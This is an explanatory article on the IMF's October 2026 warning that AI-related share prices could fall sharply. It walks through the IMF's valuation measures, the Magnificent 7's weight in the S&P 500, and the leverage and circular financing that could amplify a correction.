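# The IMF's October 2026 warning on AI share prices and the risk of a market correction

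## What the IMF said in October 2026, and the terms it uses

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. Every April and October its staff publish the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), a survey of the world's markets, banks and other lenders and the risks to them. In the opening chapter of the October 2026 issue, they named three near-term risks to the financial system. One is a fall in the prices of assets whose value depends on artificial intelligence (AI), such as the shares of large technology companies. The others are a sharp rise in the interest rates governments pay to borrow, and cyberattacks.

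The series goes back to March 2002. According to the IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026), the web page that announced the October issue, a GFSR covers current market conditions, weaknesses that could endanger the whole financial system, and whether emerging economies can keep borrowing. Staff also use it to examine the financial side of problems they identify in the World Economic Outlook, the IMF's economic forecast.

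The October 2026 issue, *Resilience, Risk, and Transformation*, came out in instalments, with a chapter on hedge funds on 6 October and one on tokenization (the recording of shares, bonds and other assets as digital tokens) on 8 October. The AI warning is in Chapter 1, "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities". The IMF scheduled its release for 10:15 a.m. on 13 October (late on 12 October in Washington) in Bangkok, where the IMF and the World Bank were holding their annual meetings. The World Economic Outlook came out the same day and was mildly positive. The IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage point, to 3.1 percent, as 耿 and 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*. The warning therefore concerns events that could spoil a fairly steady outlook, not a downturn already under way.

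According to the disclaimer in the IMF's April *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026), IMF staff write the report, and the Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, discuss and comment on it. The views are the staff's and do not necessarily represent those of the Directors or of any government. "The IMF warns" therefore does not mean that the 191 member governments have endorsed the claim that AI shares are at risk.

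Alongside Chapter 1, the IMF published a short blog post, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), which contains several of the most widely quoted figures.

### Shares, bonds and borrowed money

A share is a part of a company's ownership that gives its holder a claim on the company's future profits. A share index tracks the combined price of a list of shares, such as those of the 500 or so large American companies in the S&P 500. Most big indexes weight each company by its total market value, so a few very large companies can move the whole index up or down.

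Valuation means the price of a share compared with the profits that investors expect the company to earn. If a share costs $200 and analysts expect a profit of $10 per share over the next year, investors are paying 20 times expected profits. The price can fall for two reasons. Analysts may cut the expected profit to $7, which lowers the price to $140 even if investors still pay 20 times profits. Or the forecast may stay at $10 while investors pay only 15 times profits, which lowers the price to $150. If both happen, the price falls to $105, a little over half of what it was.

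A correction is a marked fall in asset prices after they have risen above what later news supports. The word implies that the earlier prices were too high, which nobody can be certain of until that news arrives.

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. Its yield is the annual return a buyer gets at today's price, and yield and price move in opposite directions. For example, a bond that pays $50 a year forever yields 5 percent at a price of $1,000. If buyers start to demand 6 percent, the price falls to about $833, because $50 is 6 percent of $833. Existing holders take the loss, and the government or company that issued the bond must offer the higher rate the next time it borrows.

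Leverage is the use of borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. An investor who puts $100 of savings and $100 of borrowed money into shares loses 40 percent of the savings if the shares fall 20 percent.

Economists use "financial conditions" to mean how easy and cheap it is to raise money. They judge this from interest rates, asset prices and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay compared with safe ones). Conditions tighten when borrowing gets more expensive or asset prices drop, and companies may then put off building what they had planned.

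The last term, "hyperscaler", is specific to the AI boom and means one of the largest operators of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI models run. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are the usual examples.

### Three risks, chosen for likelihood and severity

IMF staff chose the three risks based on how likely each was to set off a shock and how severely it could affect markets, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, an account of the report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A risk can be listed because its effects would be severe, even if it isn't especially likely, so the inclusion of AI is not a forecast that AI shares will fall.

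Staff found that markets had held up well during 2026, supported by strong company profits and steady growth, and that heavy investment in AI companies had helped to offset the drag from geopolitical tension and uncertain government policy. Financial conditions were still fairly loose, but staff worried that they could tighten suddenly and named the three risks as possible near-term causes.

Government bond yields had already climbed by October. Vamvakidis and Wu attribute this to higher energy prices, which revived inflation, to concern about government finances and, in some countries, to stronger growth than expected. Part of the rise is in the term premium, the extra yield that investors want for tying up their money for many years. IMF staff place this premium at the upper end of its historical range, especially for the bonds of advanced economies. Hedge funds have unwound some of their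 leveraged trades in American and euro area government bonds, but enough remain that a disorderly sell-off is still possible.

According to the blog post, cyberattackers now exploit software flaws sooner. In more than 70 percent of reported cases so far in 2026, the software's maker had had almost no time to repair the flaw before attackers exploited it. That is more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days. An attack on a major bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could interrupt payments, trading or access to deposits, and the disruption could spread from firm to firm. The most advanced AI models could speed up both attacks and defences.

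These risks are linked. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that higher bond yields could lower the value of other assets, including AI-related ones. Investors value a future profit at the amount they would have to invest today, at current interest rates, to have the same sum when the profit arrives. At 4 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now. At 6 percent it is worth about $56, a drop of 17 percent. The same change in rates lowers the value of a profit due next year by only about 2 percent. A rise in yields therefore does the most harm to companies whose share prices depend on profits far in the future, and many of the hopes for AI are about the 2030s.

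The AI boom may also add to the pressure on yields, because AI companies have reportedly been issuing so much debt that it could compete with government bonds for investors' money. Several hyperscalers are also the leading cloud providers, so a serious attack on the cloud would hit companies at the centre of the boom.

### The wording of the AI warning

The most widely circulated English summary of the report states the AI risk in one sentence. In the version in Slashdot's *IMF Warns of the Real AI Threat* (2026), "weaker or less durable investment and profitability" in AI could lead to a correction in the prices of AI-related assets, "amplified by rising leverage and concentrated exposures". Slashdot, a technology news site, took the summary from a reader's submission and did not say who wrote it. Yicai's Chinese account matches it almost clause for clause, so both probably come from the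 IMF's own summary. Yicai also includes circular financing, in which a company funds another that commits to buy the funder's services or chips, among the things that would deepen a fall.

The IMF's "less durable" condition could be met without any company losing money. AI profits would only have to level off sooner than investors had assumed, because today's share prices already include the profits expected in later years. The Xinhua report describes AI investment and profitability weakening or "continuing to decline", which is a harsher condition than the English wording or the Yicai account supports. The warning covers both investment and profits, which are hard to separate in this industry because a hyperscaler's spending on chips is the chipmaker's revenue. A cut in investment by one company would soon reduce sales at another.

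"AI-related assets" takes in more than shares. Companies have borrowed to build data centres, so lenders and bondholders are exposed too.

Vamvakidis and Wu describe leverage, concentrated exposures and circular financing as things that would deepen a fall. Leverage here means borrowing, both by hyperscalers, which are borrowing more, and by investors, who are borrowing to buy AI shares. Concentrated exposures means that many investors have a large part of their money in the same few companies, so they would all take losses on the same day and might all want to sell. Circular financing ties AI companies' fortunes together through deals that the blog post puts at $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments.

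The core companies of the AI industry have been profitable so far, and IMF staff reportedly credit this with easing the pressure on the valuations of AI shares. If a share price doubles while expected profits also double, investors pay no more for each dollar of expected profit than they did before. This differs from a boom in which prices rise rapidly for companies that earn nothing, and anyone who cites the IMF for the claim that AI is a bubble ought to cite this as well. But past profits don't settle how reassuring this is, because the risk that staff describe is that such profits may not last.

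A year earlier, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) had already raised the prospect of a "sudden, sharp correction", a phrase that BusinessWorld quoted at the time.

### Triggers and amplifiers

The analysis depends on distinguishing triggers from amplifiers. A trigger is an event or piece of news that starts a fall in prices, such as a run of disappointing profits at AI companies. An amplifier is an existing weakness that makes the fall larger or spreads it to people who never owned the asset. IMF staff usually call amplifiers "vulnerabilities". In the foreword to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* for April 2026, they describe their method as a "vulnerability-based framework" and name leverage, mismatches and interconnectedness as examples. They add that recent market performance alone is a poor guide to risk. The borrowing behind a rising market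 can grow for years without showing in prices.

A 20 percent fall in AI shares does more damage when many holders bought them with borrowed money. If households and funds bought with their own money, they become poorer and may spend less, but the effects roughly end there. If many borrowed, their lenders ask for repayment and they sell whatever they can, including assets unrelated to AI. Those prices fall too, more borrowers run into trouble, and banks that have taken losses become reluctant to lend to anyone.

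This is why IMF staff can call the three risks salient and also hold that they need not threaten financial stability by themselves. 耿 and 刘 report that the risks become systemic if weaknesses in the financial system amplify them, and that they could then damage the supply of credit and, in turn, the wider economy. The World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the IMF report as taking another financial crisis for granted, even though it quotes the clause that makes the danger conditional, "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities".

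The IMF still lists many vulnerabilities. Insurers and pension funds have bought more assets that are hard to sell quickly, which could force them to sell other assets in a hurry when they need cash. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, have promised loans on demand, and borrowers would be most likely to draw on them when money is scarce. Hedge funds use leverage and often crowd into the same trades. In the IMF's stress test, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets fell below regulatory limits.

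Staff also found that large banks and companies have solid finances. Households have reduced their debts and added to their wealth in recent years, so staff think they are unlikely to be the source of a crisis. A fall in share or house prices could still cut household spending, and would hurt poorer households disproportionately.

Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit leverage in AI, private credit and other lending outside the banks, partly by making banks hold more capital against loans to those sectors and by capping the amount of those loans. They do not propose trying to bring AI share prices down. They also call for sustainable public debt and stronger cyber defences. They consider action urgent because governments with high debts, high borrowing costs and returning inflation have much less room than in the past to rescue an economy after a shock.

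The IMF's case about AI thus has several steps, and some can be stronger than others. First, share prices have to be high enough, and depend on few enough companies, for a fall to matter. A trigger then makes investors lower their expectations. Amplifiers, chiefly borrowed money and deals between AI companies, determine how far prices fall. A large fall would slow economic growth as households spend less and companies cut investment. The losses would finally reach the banks, whose capital determines whether they can keep lending.

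## How the IMF measures whether share prices are too high

Nobody can observe what a share is worth, because that depends on future profits, so IMF staff judge share prices indirectly. They compare prices with expected profits, rank that ratio against its past levels, and estimate what investors would normally pay given current growth prospects and interest rates. Using these methods in October 2025, they estimated that American share prices were well above the level justified by fundamentals (profits and interest rates), though not as far above as in the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000.

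### The forward price-earnings ratio

IMF staff start from the forward price-earnings ratio, which is the price of a share divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. A share that costs $125 and is expected to earn $5 has a ratio of 25. For a whole index, the ratio is the combined value of all the companies divided by their combined expected profits.

IMF staff convert the ratio into a percentile, its rank among past readings, because a ratio of 25 is neither high nor low in itself. According to the IMF's October 2025 report, the ratio for the S&P 500 then stood at about the 96th percentile since 1990, meaning that investors had paid more for a dollar of expected profit only about 4 percent of the time. The ratio was also higher than in other advanced economies and in emerging markets. Much of the increase was recent, because share prices had dropped in April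 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs, and had then recovered faster than expected profits grew.

A percentile shows how a reading ranks against past readings, but not how far above them it is. Two ratios in the top 4 percent can have almost the same percentile even when one is much higher. The rank also depends on the starting year. A history that begins in 1990 includes the dot-com boom, which makes later high readings look less unusual than they would compared with a calmer period.

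IMF staff also doubt the comparison because the economy and the stock market have changed a great deal since 1990. If fast-growing technology companies now make up more of the index than they did then, investors have a good reason to pay a higher ratio for it. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The American index contains more large technology companies than most, so it could trade at a higher ratio than a European one even if investors valued every company in both by the same standard.

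### How a small change in expected growth moves a price

The constant-growth formula, a standard textbook model of share prices, shows why growth has such a large effect:

P = D / (r − g)

P is the price, D is the dividend expected next year (the part of the profit that a company pays out to shareholders), r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow forever. The formula works only if r is larger than g.

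Suppose the company behind the $125 share pays out half of its $5 profit per share, so that D is $2.50. Investors require a return (r) of 8 percent and expect growth (g) of 6 percent. The gap between r and g is 2 percentage points, and $2.50 divided by 0.02 is $125. If investors lower their forecast of long-term growth by half a percentage point, to 5.5 percent, the gap becomes 2.5 points and the price drops to $100. The share loses a fifth of its value even though next year's profit is unchanged.

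The effect is much weaker for a company with modest prospects. With the same dividend and required return but expected growth of only 3 percent, the share is worth $50, or 10 times earnings. Cutting expected growth by half a point lowers that to about $45, a loss of 9 percent. Shares with high price-to-earnings ratios are therefore more sensitive to a cut in expected growth, even if investors had good reason to buy them.

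The formula also shows how one disappointment can lower both the profit forecast and the ratio. If a poor result cuts expected earnings from $5 to $4.50, and persuades investors to expect growth of 5.5 percent instead of 6, the price becomes half of $4.50, or $2.25, divided by 0.025, which is $90. The ratio falls from 25 to 20, and the price falls 28 percent from $125.

No company can grow by 6 percent forever in an economy that grows more slowly, since it would eventually be larger than the economy. Analysts therefore often assume a period of fast growth followed by a slower, permanent rate. If the same share's dividends grow by 15 percent a year until the tenth year and by 4 percent a year after that, the share is worth about $137 at a required return of 8 percent. If the fast growth ends in the fifth year, it is worth about $91, a third less. The second case illustrates what the IMF calls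 "less durable" profitability. Next year's profit is $5 in both cases, so at the same share price the forward price-earnings ratio is the same whether the fast growth will last ten years or five.

### The equity risk premium

The required return r is the yield on a safe government bond, which investors could earn instead, plus the equity risk premium, the extra return they want for bearing the risk of shares. When the premium is small, share prices can fall a long way if investors become nervous and demand a larger one.

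Analysts have to estimate the premium, because investors don't announce the return they require. One method rearranges the constant-growth formula so that r equals the dividend yield (D divided by P) plus g. The $125 share has a dividend yield of 2 percent, and adding growth of 6 percent gives an expected return of 8 percent. If government bonds yield 4.5 percent, the premium is 3.5 percent. This estimate depends on the growth forecast, so an analyst who expects growth of 5 percent would find a premium of only 2.5 percent for the same share at the same price.

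A quicker method, which doesn't require a forecast of long-run growth, is to subtract the bond yield from the earnings yield. The earnings yield is the inverse of the price-earnings ratio, so a ratio of 25 means an earnings yield of 4 percent. For the example share, the result is minus 0.5 percentage points. A negative result doesn't prove that investors have made a mistake, because profits can grow while a normal bond's payments are fixed. Some analysts subtract the bond yield after inflation instead, reasoning that profits tend to rise with inflation.

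The premium is vague, but it takes into account what investors could earn elsewhere, which the price-earnings ratio leaves out. Paying 25 times earnings is easier to defend when bonds yield 2 percent than when they yield 5 percent. This matters more in 2026 than it did a few years ago, since Vamvakidis and Wu think government bond yields may be moving back toward their levels before the 2008 global financial crisis. In the example, raising the required return by half a percentage point lowers the price from $125 to $100, the same effect as cutting growth by half a point. If yields rise and share prices hold steady, investors must have come to expect faster growth or accepted a smaller premium. Expecting faster growth is reasonable when yields are rising because the economy is strong, but harder to defend when the cause is inflation or worry about government debt.

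IMF staff use the premium as an input to their valuation model and give no separate figure for it in their October 2025 discussion of share prices.

### The staff model of fair value

The model estimates what the forward price-earnings ratio ought to be under present conditions, so that staff don't have to compare the actual ratio with an average of very different decades. It extends a model the IMF described in an annex to its October 2019 report. Staff relate the level of the share index to stand-ins for earnings growth, the equity risk premium and the term premium on long-term bonds. These match the constant-growth formula fairly well, since earnings growth corresponds to g and the two premiums are both parts of r.

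There is no single correct stand-in for any of the three, so staff try many combinations. They estimate each one on random samples of weekly data from the preceding five years, a technique called bootstrapping, which produces 3,600 estimates of fair value for every date. They then take a weighted average, giving more weight to combinations that explain more of the past movement in share prices. If one combination implied a ratio of 19 and explained 90 percent of past movements, and another implied 22 and explained 60 percent, the weighted average would be 20.2. The spread among the 3,600 estimates indicates how much the result depends on the choice of stand-ins and weeks.

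For October 2025, the model's estimate of the fair ratio for the S&P 500 was at about the 81st percentile of the ratio's history since 1990, while the actual ratio was at about the 96th. Staff concluded that shares were overvalued by "about 10 percentage points". They added that the gap had been wider in several earlier episodes, including the dot-com boom.

The 81st percentile means that, by the IMF's estimate, conditions in 2025 justified a higher ratio than investors had paid in about four-fifths of the period since 1990. In the model, a good part of the extreme ranking, at the 96th percentile, was a normal response to growth prospects and the returns that investors required. The phrase "well above fundamentals" in the report's summary refers to the part that these factors did not explain.

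The report is unclear about the size of that remainder. Its text gives the gap as 10 percentage points and the label on the chart gives it as 10 percentile points, but the difference between the 96th and the 81st percentile is 15. The note under the chart defines the gap as the percent difference between the actual and the estimated value. The note may be right, in which case the actual ratio was 10 percent above the fair one and share prices would have had to fall by about 9 percent to reach fair value, if profit forecasts stayed the same. A fall of that size would not be a crash, but prices could also fall below fair value, and the IMF's record since 1995 includes periods of undervaluation.

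IMF staff also described corporate bond prices as fairly stretched. The extra yield that companies pay compared with governments had narrowed since April 2025, which meant that lenders, like shareholders, were accepting less reward for risk.

### Weak points of the model

The five-year window is the part of the method most likely to mislead in a long boom. Staff estimate the normal relation between prices and fundamentals from recent prices, so if investors overpay for several years, the estimate of a normal price gradually rises. The AI boom began with the success of the chatbot ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. By October 2025, the boom filled almost three of the five years in the window. If staff used the same method in October 2026, it filled almost four.

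The model can still detect booms. It shows a large overvaluation in early 2000, even though the window for that date also contained years of rising internet shares, presumably because prices rose much faster than the stand-ins for growth and risk could explain. The gap would be smaller if prices rose more slowly or if profit forecasts rose with them, and the AI boom has been closer to this. So the finding that shares were less overvalued in 2025 than in the dot-com boom indicates how well prices matched expectations at the time, but it is little evidence that the expectations were better.

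If analysts are too hopeful about AI, their forecasts of earnings growth will be too high, and so will any stand-in based on those forecasts and the model's resulting fair value. The model can show that investors are paying more than usual for a given amount of expected growth, but not that the growth won't happen, which is what the IMF is worried about. Weighting the estimates by how well they fit past prices doesn't solve this problem, since a measure of optimism that rises along with share prices will fit them very well.

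All 3,600 estimates use the same period of about 260 weeks and the same short list of inputs. If those five years were unusual, every estimate would be affected, so the large number of estimates should not inspire too much confidence.

Finally, the model covers the whole S&P 500, and an index can hide large differences between its members. If a third of the index's value were in companies at 30 times earnings and the rest in companies at 20 times, its ratio would be 22.5, which is not typical of either group. The October 2025 readings therefore don't measure AI shares specifically, although a few very large technology companies have enough weight in the index to influence them heavily.

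### What staff found in October 2026

Vamvakidis and Wu's summary of the October 2026 chapter gives no price-earnings ratio, equity risk premium or estimate of overvaluation, and neither does Yicai's long account of the chapter. The 96th percentile and the gap of about 10 points are from October 2025, so they are a year out of date as the IMF's current view.

The IMF did judge whether the pressure on valuations was growing or easing. Vamvakidis and Wu describe the profit growth of the companies behind the AI boom as exceptional, and staff thought these profits had taken some pressure off valuations. This is almost the reverse of October 2025, when prices had risen faster than expected profits.

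A fall in the ratio of price to expected earnings is reassuring only if the higher earnings last. Suppose the $125 share rises by a fifth over a year, to $150, while its expected earnings rise by half, from $5 to $7.50. The ratio drops from 25 to 20, so the share looks less overpriced even though it costs $25 more. If earnings then fall back to $5 and investors still pay 20 times earnings, the price drops to $100, a loss of a third.

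Newspapers have drawn different conclusions from the chapter. In *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), International Finance News, a Chinese newspaper, lists excessive valuations of AI-related assets among the main risks and treats high valuations and rising debt at AI companies as one reason for the elevated danger. Yicai emphasizes that profits might weaken or not last. The two accounts are compatible, because a valuation can ease and still be high. But Vamvakidis and Wu are closer to Yicai's version, since they write that faltering investment and profits could challenge "optimistic expectations" and don't state that AI shares are overvalued.

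A month later, the IMF was closely watching the volatility in AI share valuations but thought it was too early to tell whether investors were changing their minds about AI, as Reuters reported in *IMF monitoring AI developments, too early to say if AI reassessment underway* (2026). That caution fits the limits of valuation measures. A high ratio means that the price reflects high hopes and that investors could lose a lot if they are disappointed. It doesn't show when a disappointment might come, and shares can stay expensive for years.

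### Are high prices a fair reflection of high profits?

There is a serious argument that high AI share prices are justified. The leading AI companies make a great deal of money, and analysts have had reason to raise their forecasts. During 2025, analysts cut the profit margins (profit as a share of sales) they expected from most large American companies, partly because of tariffs. But they raised their margin forecasts for the Magnificent 7 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), according to the IMF. It is reasonable for investors to pay more for companies whose prospects are improving while others' are getting worse.

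Orders also support the profit forecasts. The IMF's October 2026 report distinguishes "core" AI companies from others, as Tom's Hardware notes in *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. The website guesses that the core consists of chipmakers such as TSMC, Nvidia and AMD and makers of memory and storage such as SK hynix, Micron and Western Digital, but this is not the IMF's list. Tom's Hardware says these companies have already sold most of their production for years ahead. A forecast of next year's profit based on signed orders is more reliable than one based on enthusiasm, provided that the customers can pay.

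The next few years account for little of a share's price. For the $125 share under the first set of assumptions (a dividend of $2.50 next year, growth of 6 percent and a required return of 8 percent), the first three years of dividends are worth about $6.80 today, or roughly 5 percent of the price. Full order books for three years would make that part nearly certain, but the other 95 percent would still depend on what happens afterwards.

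Profits may also be at their most misleading when an industry is investing heavily, because of the way accountants spread costs. If a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips that cost $20 billion to make and should last five years, the chipmaker reports a profit of $40 billion at once, while the hyperscaler reports a cost of only $12 billion a year. Together they add $28 billion to the index's profits in the first year, before any customer has paid for an AI service that runs on those chips. If the hyperscaler buys nothing the next year and the chips have still brought in no revenue, the same deal subtracts $12 billion. This accounting is legitimate, and in a steady industry the effect would roughly cancel out. In a boom, it raises the profits used in the price-earnings ratio, making shares look cheaper than they may turn out to be.

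High profit margins raise a similar doubt. The IMF noted in October 2025 that margins in the main economies were high compared with their median over the past decade. If an index trades at 22 times earnings and its companies keep 13 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, a drop to 10 cents because of competition or higher costs would cut profits by 23 percent on the same sales. At an unchanged price, the index would then trade at almost 29 times earnings. Investors can reasonably ignore this calculation if they think AI has raised margins permanently, but not if they think unusual margins attract competitors.

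The price-earnings ratio can also hide debt. A business worth $1,000 that earns $50 a year and has no debt has a ratio of 20. If it owes $400 at 5 percent interest, its profit after interest is $30, its shares are worth $600, and the ratio is still 20. But if the business loses a fifth of its value, its shares fall by 20 percent without the debt and by a third with it. Enterprise value does count debt, because it is the value of a company's shares plus its debts, less its cash. In April 2026, IMF staff thought that a slowdown in AI investment would reduce the enterprise value of some companies that relied on circular financing, but they judged the effect on financial stability to be modest at that point. Hyperscalers are now borrowing more, so a steady price-earnings ratio is less reassuring than it was when they paid for their data centres out of profits.

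The reassurance also doesn't apply to every company in the industry. A company that makes a loss has no meaningful price-earnings ratio, and a company whose shares don't trade on an exchange isn't in any share index. Strong profits at the chipmakers can lower the index's ratio while the companies that buy or rent the chips are still losing money.

On balance, the defence is right about the present but doesn't address the IMF's concern. Optimists and pessimists can agree on what Nvidia will earn over the next 12 months and still disagree by a third or more about what its shares are worth, because they expect different earnings in later years, which the forward price-to-earnings ratio leaves out.

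## How much of the stock market rests on a few AI companies

In October 2026, the seven technology companies known as the Magnificent 7 made up more than 35 percent of the S&P 500's value, up from 12 percent ten years earlier. International Finance News gives these figures in its account of the IMF report and adds that the companies' combined value had risen by more than half in two years. Economists use "concentration" to mean the share of a market's total value that lies in its few largest companies. The damage bad news about AI could do to the whole market depends on concentration as well as on whether AI shares are too expensive.

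### How the largest companies move an index

The S&P 500 weights each company by the total value of its publicly tradable shares. The index's return is the sum of each company's return multiplied by its weight. In an index of three companies worth $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, a 10 percent rise in the largest lifts the index by 6 percent, while the same rise in the smallest lifts it by 1 percent.

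The Magnificent 7 make up 35 percent of the index, whereas any seven companies would make up 1.4 percent if all 500 had equal weights. The seven average 5 percent each, while the other 493 average about 0.13 percent. On average, one of the seven therefore moves the index as much as 38 of the others.

A company's weight in an index also grows automatically when its share price rises faster than the others. If a company with a weight of 5 percent doubles in price while other prices stay the same, its weight rises to 9.5 percent, and the same percentage change in its price then moves the index almost twice as much as before. After a long run of success, the index therefore depends most on the companies whose prices have risen furthest.

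Suppose the seven companies' shares fall by 30 percent and the rest don't change. The seven make up 35 percent of the index, so the index falls by 10.5 percent. If the other companies' shares also fall by 10 percent, the index loses another 6.5 percentage points, for a total of 17 percent. When the seven made up 12 percent of the index, the same falls would have lowered the index by 3.6 percent in the first case and 12.4 percent in the second. These falls are illustrations, not IMF forecasts.

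The rest of the market could rise if investors who sold AI shares bought others. But the other 493 companies would have to gain about 16 percent to make up for a 30 percent fall in the seven. When the seven made up 12 percent of the index, a gain of about 4 percent would have been enough.

### Where the 35 percent figure comes from

The October 2026 figures probably come from the reporters, not the IMF. The Chinese outlet International Finance News credits the IMF with observing that the weight of large American technology companies keeps rising, but gives no source for the figures. Amprazis (2026), in *ΔΝΤ*, an article for the Greek website Techmaniacs, gives the same three figures and links the 35 percent to an earlier Techmaniacs article. Vamvakidis and Wu give no index weights in their blog post. The two news articles may share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The Chinese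 article converts a dollar amount into British pounds, which suggests that some of its material came from a British news report.

The 35 percent figure is still plausible, because IMF staff put the seven companies' share at 33 percent in October 2025. If both figures are right, the seven gained about 9 percent relative to the rest of the index over the following year. Over the whole decade, as their share rose from 12 to 35 percent, their value relative to the rest roughly quadrupled. Most of the increase in concentration therefore happened before October 2025, and the IMF was already worried about it then.

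Twin Cities News Talk's *AI Market Correction Could Have Global Consequences* (2026) presents the older figure, 33 percent, as a finding of the October 2026 report. It also attributes the phrase "well above fundamentals" to that report, though the phrase comes from the 2025 edition, and it cites the American budget deficit for fiscal 2025. The article seems to mix up the two years.

The comparison with ten years earlier somewhat exaggerates the rise in concentration, because it tracks the companies that are largest today. Nvidia was fairly small in 2016, and Tesla didn't join the S&P 500 until December 2020. Other companies, such as the oil producer Exxon Mobil, were among the largest then. The seven largest companies of 2016 therefore probably had a combined weight of more than 12 percent. A fair measure of the rise would compare the largest companies at each date.

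The Magnificent 7 are also only a rough stand-in for "AI companies", so the 35 percent includes some business that has little to do with AI and leaves out some that depends on it. Apple earns most of its money from phones and Tesla from cars. Broadcom and Oracle depend heavily on AI spending and are in the S&P 500, but they aren't among the seven. Some of the most important AI suppliers, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, aren't in the index at all.

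### More concentrated than in the dot-com boom

IMF staff found in October 2025 that the S&P 500 was substantially more concentrated in a few companies than it had been during the dot-com boom. The Magnificent 7 alone made up 33 percent of the index. Information technology companies made up 35 percent, about the same share as during the boom.

The sector's 35 percent and the seven companies' share cover different but overlapping groups of companies. The companies that compile the index count Alphabet and Meta as communication services, and Amazon and Tesla as sellers of consumer goods, so only Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to both groups. Adding the two percentages would count those three twice.

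IMF staff based the comparison on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of each company's weight. Squaring gives large companies far more influence, since a weight of 5 percent contributes 25 times as much as a weight of 1 percent. Staff then divided 1 by the sum to get the number of equally weighted companies that would be just as concentrated.

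For 500 companies of equal size, each weight is 0.002, the squared weights add up to 0.002, and dividing 1 by that total gives 500. If seven companies share 35 percent of the index equally and the other 493 share 65 percent equally, the squared weights add up to about 0.0184, which gives about 54. By this measure, the index is only as diversified as one with about 54 companies of equal size. The true number must be lower, because companies within each group differ in size, which raises the total of the squares.

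This method counts whichever companies were large at each date, so it avoids the bias of tracing today's winners back in time, and it still shows a big change. An index of 100 companies can never score above 100, so IMF staff divided each index's score by its number of companies to compare countries. On this scale, the S&P 500 had become about 20 percentage points more concentrated over the past decade. For an index of 500, that is like losing about 100 equally weighted companies.

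Concentration had risen far less in the other indexes staff examined, those for the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and China. Investors who hold only shares from those markets are less exposed to a few companies, but many investors outside the United States also own American shares.

Amprazis writes that international markets have never depended so heavily on so few companies. The IMF also called the S&P 500's concentration a historic high. However, its chart starts in 1990, so it allows a comparison with the dot-com boom but not with earlier markets.

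The same IMF report put overvaluation in 2025 below its dot-com level, even though it found that concentration risk was higher. Readers who saw only the Irish Times headline, *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025), could have concluded that shares were more overpriced than in the dot-com boom.

### Why concentration is a problem even at fair prices

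High share prices and concentration are separate risks, and an index can have one without the other. If 500 companies of similar size in unrelated industries were all overpriced, each might disappoint investors at a different time, and the index could decline slowly. If a few companies make up a third of the index, one piece of news can bring it down sharply, even if their prices were reasonable the day before.

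How sharply the index falls depends on whether the large companies fall together. Suppose each of the seven has a weight of 5 percent and its price typically swings by 30 percent a year. If the swings were unrelated, some companies would usually rise while others fell, and the group would typically move the index by about 4 percent. If all seven always moved together, the group would move it by 10.5 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from the companies' weights.

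Four of the seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) are hyperscalers, and Nvidia sells them chips, so all five would suffer if businesses wanted less AI than expected. Their costs are linked too. In October 2025, IMF staff pointed out that tariffs on chips, steel, aluminium and copper could raise the cost of data centres and reduce the profit margins of companies that provide AI services.

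Investors also tend to react to AI companies as a group. International Finance News reports that semiconductor shares fell on 13 October 2026 after the head of Broadcom compared many AI investors to casino gamblers. The remark contained no news about any company's sales.

Still, the seven wouldn't always move together. If Microsoft and Meta cut their spending on data centres because they had found a cheaper way to run their models, Nvidia would lose sales, but those two companies would save money and their shares might rise. Apple and Tesla might hardly be affected. A 30 percent fall in all seven fits a broad loss of confidence in AI better than a problem at one company or a change in how companies build data centres.

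### Index funds and household savings

An index fund buys shares in the companies in an index in proportion to their weights, to give savers the same return as the index at low cost. The fund's managers don't judge whether the shares are good value. More than $35 of every $100 paid into an S&P 500 fund goes into the Magnificent 7, even if the saver chose the fund to avoid betting on a few companies.

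Shares made up about 30 percent of American households' total assets, according to the IMF's October 2025 report, and this proportion had been rising since the global financial crisis. Much of the increase was in funds that track indexes, especially the S&P 500. Many people hold these funds through workplace retirement accounts. If all the shares households own followed the S&P 500, about a tenth of household assets would now be in the seven companies, and the 17 percent fall in the earlier example would cost households about 5 percent of their total assets.

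Index funds don't necessarily make a fall in share prices worse. When a share's price falls, its weight in the fund falls in line with its weight in the index, so the fund doesn't need to sell. It sells only when savers withdraw money, and then it sells a little of everything it holds. If many savers withdrew at once, trouble at the largest companies could therefore lead to sales of shares in companies with no connection to AI.

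Savers can avoid much of this concentration by choosing an equal-weight fund, which puts 0.2 percent of its money into each of the 500 companies. Such a fund must keep selling shares that have risen and buying shares that have lagged, so its savers would have missed much of the Magnificent 7's gains over the past decade. The large profits from concentration help to explain why so few investors object to it.

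### What the companies' profits do and don't answer

The main argument against this worry is that the largest companies are large because they earn so much. Vamvakidis and Wu stress the AI companies' exceptional profit growth but don't give the Magnificent 7's share of American profits. That share would help show how much of the concentration comes from current earnings and how much from hopes about the future.

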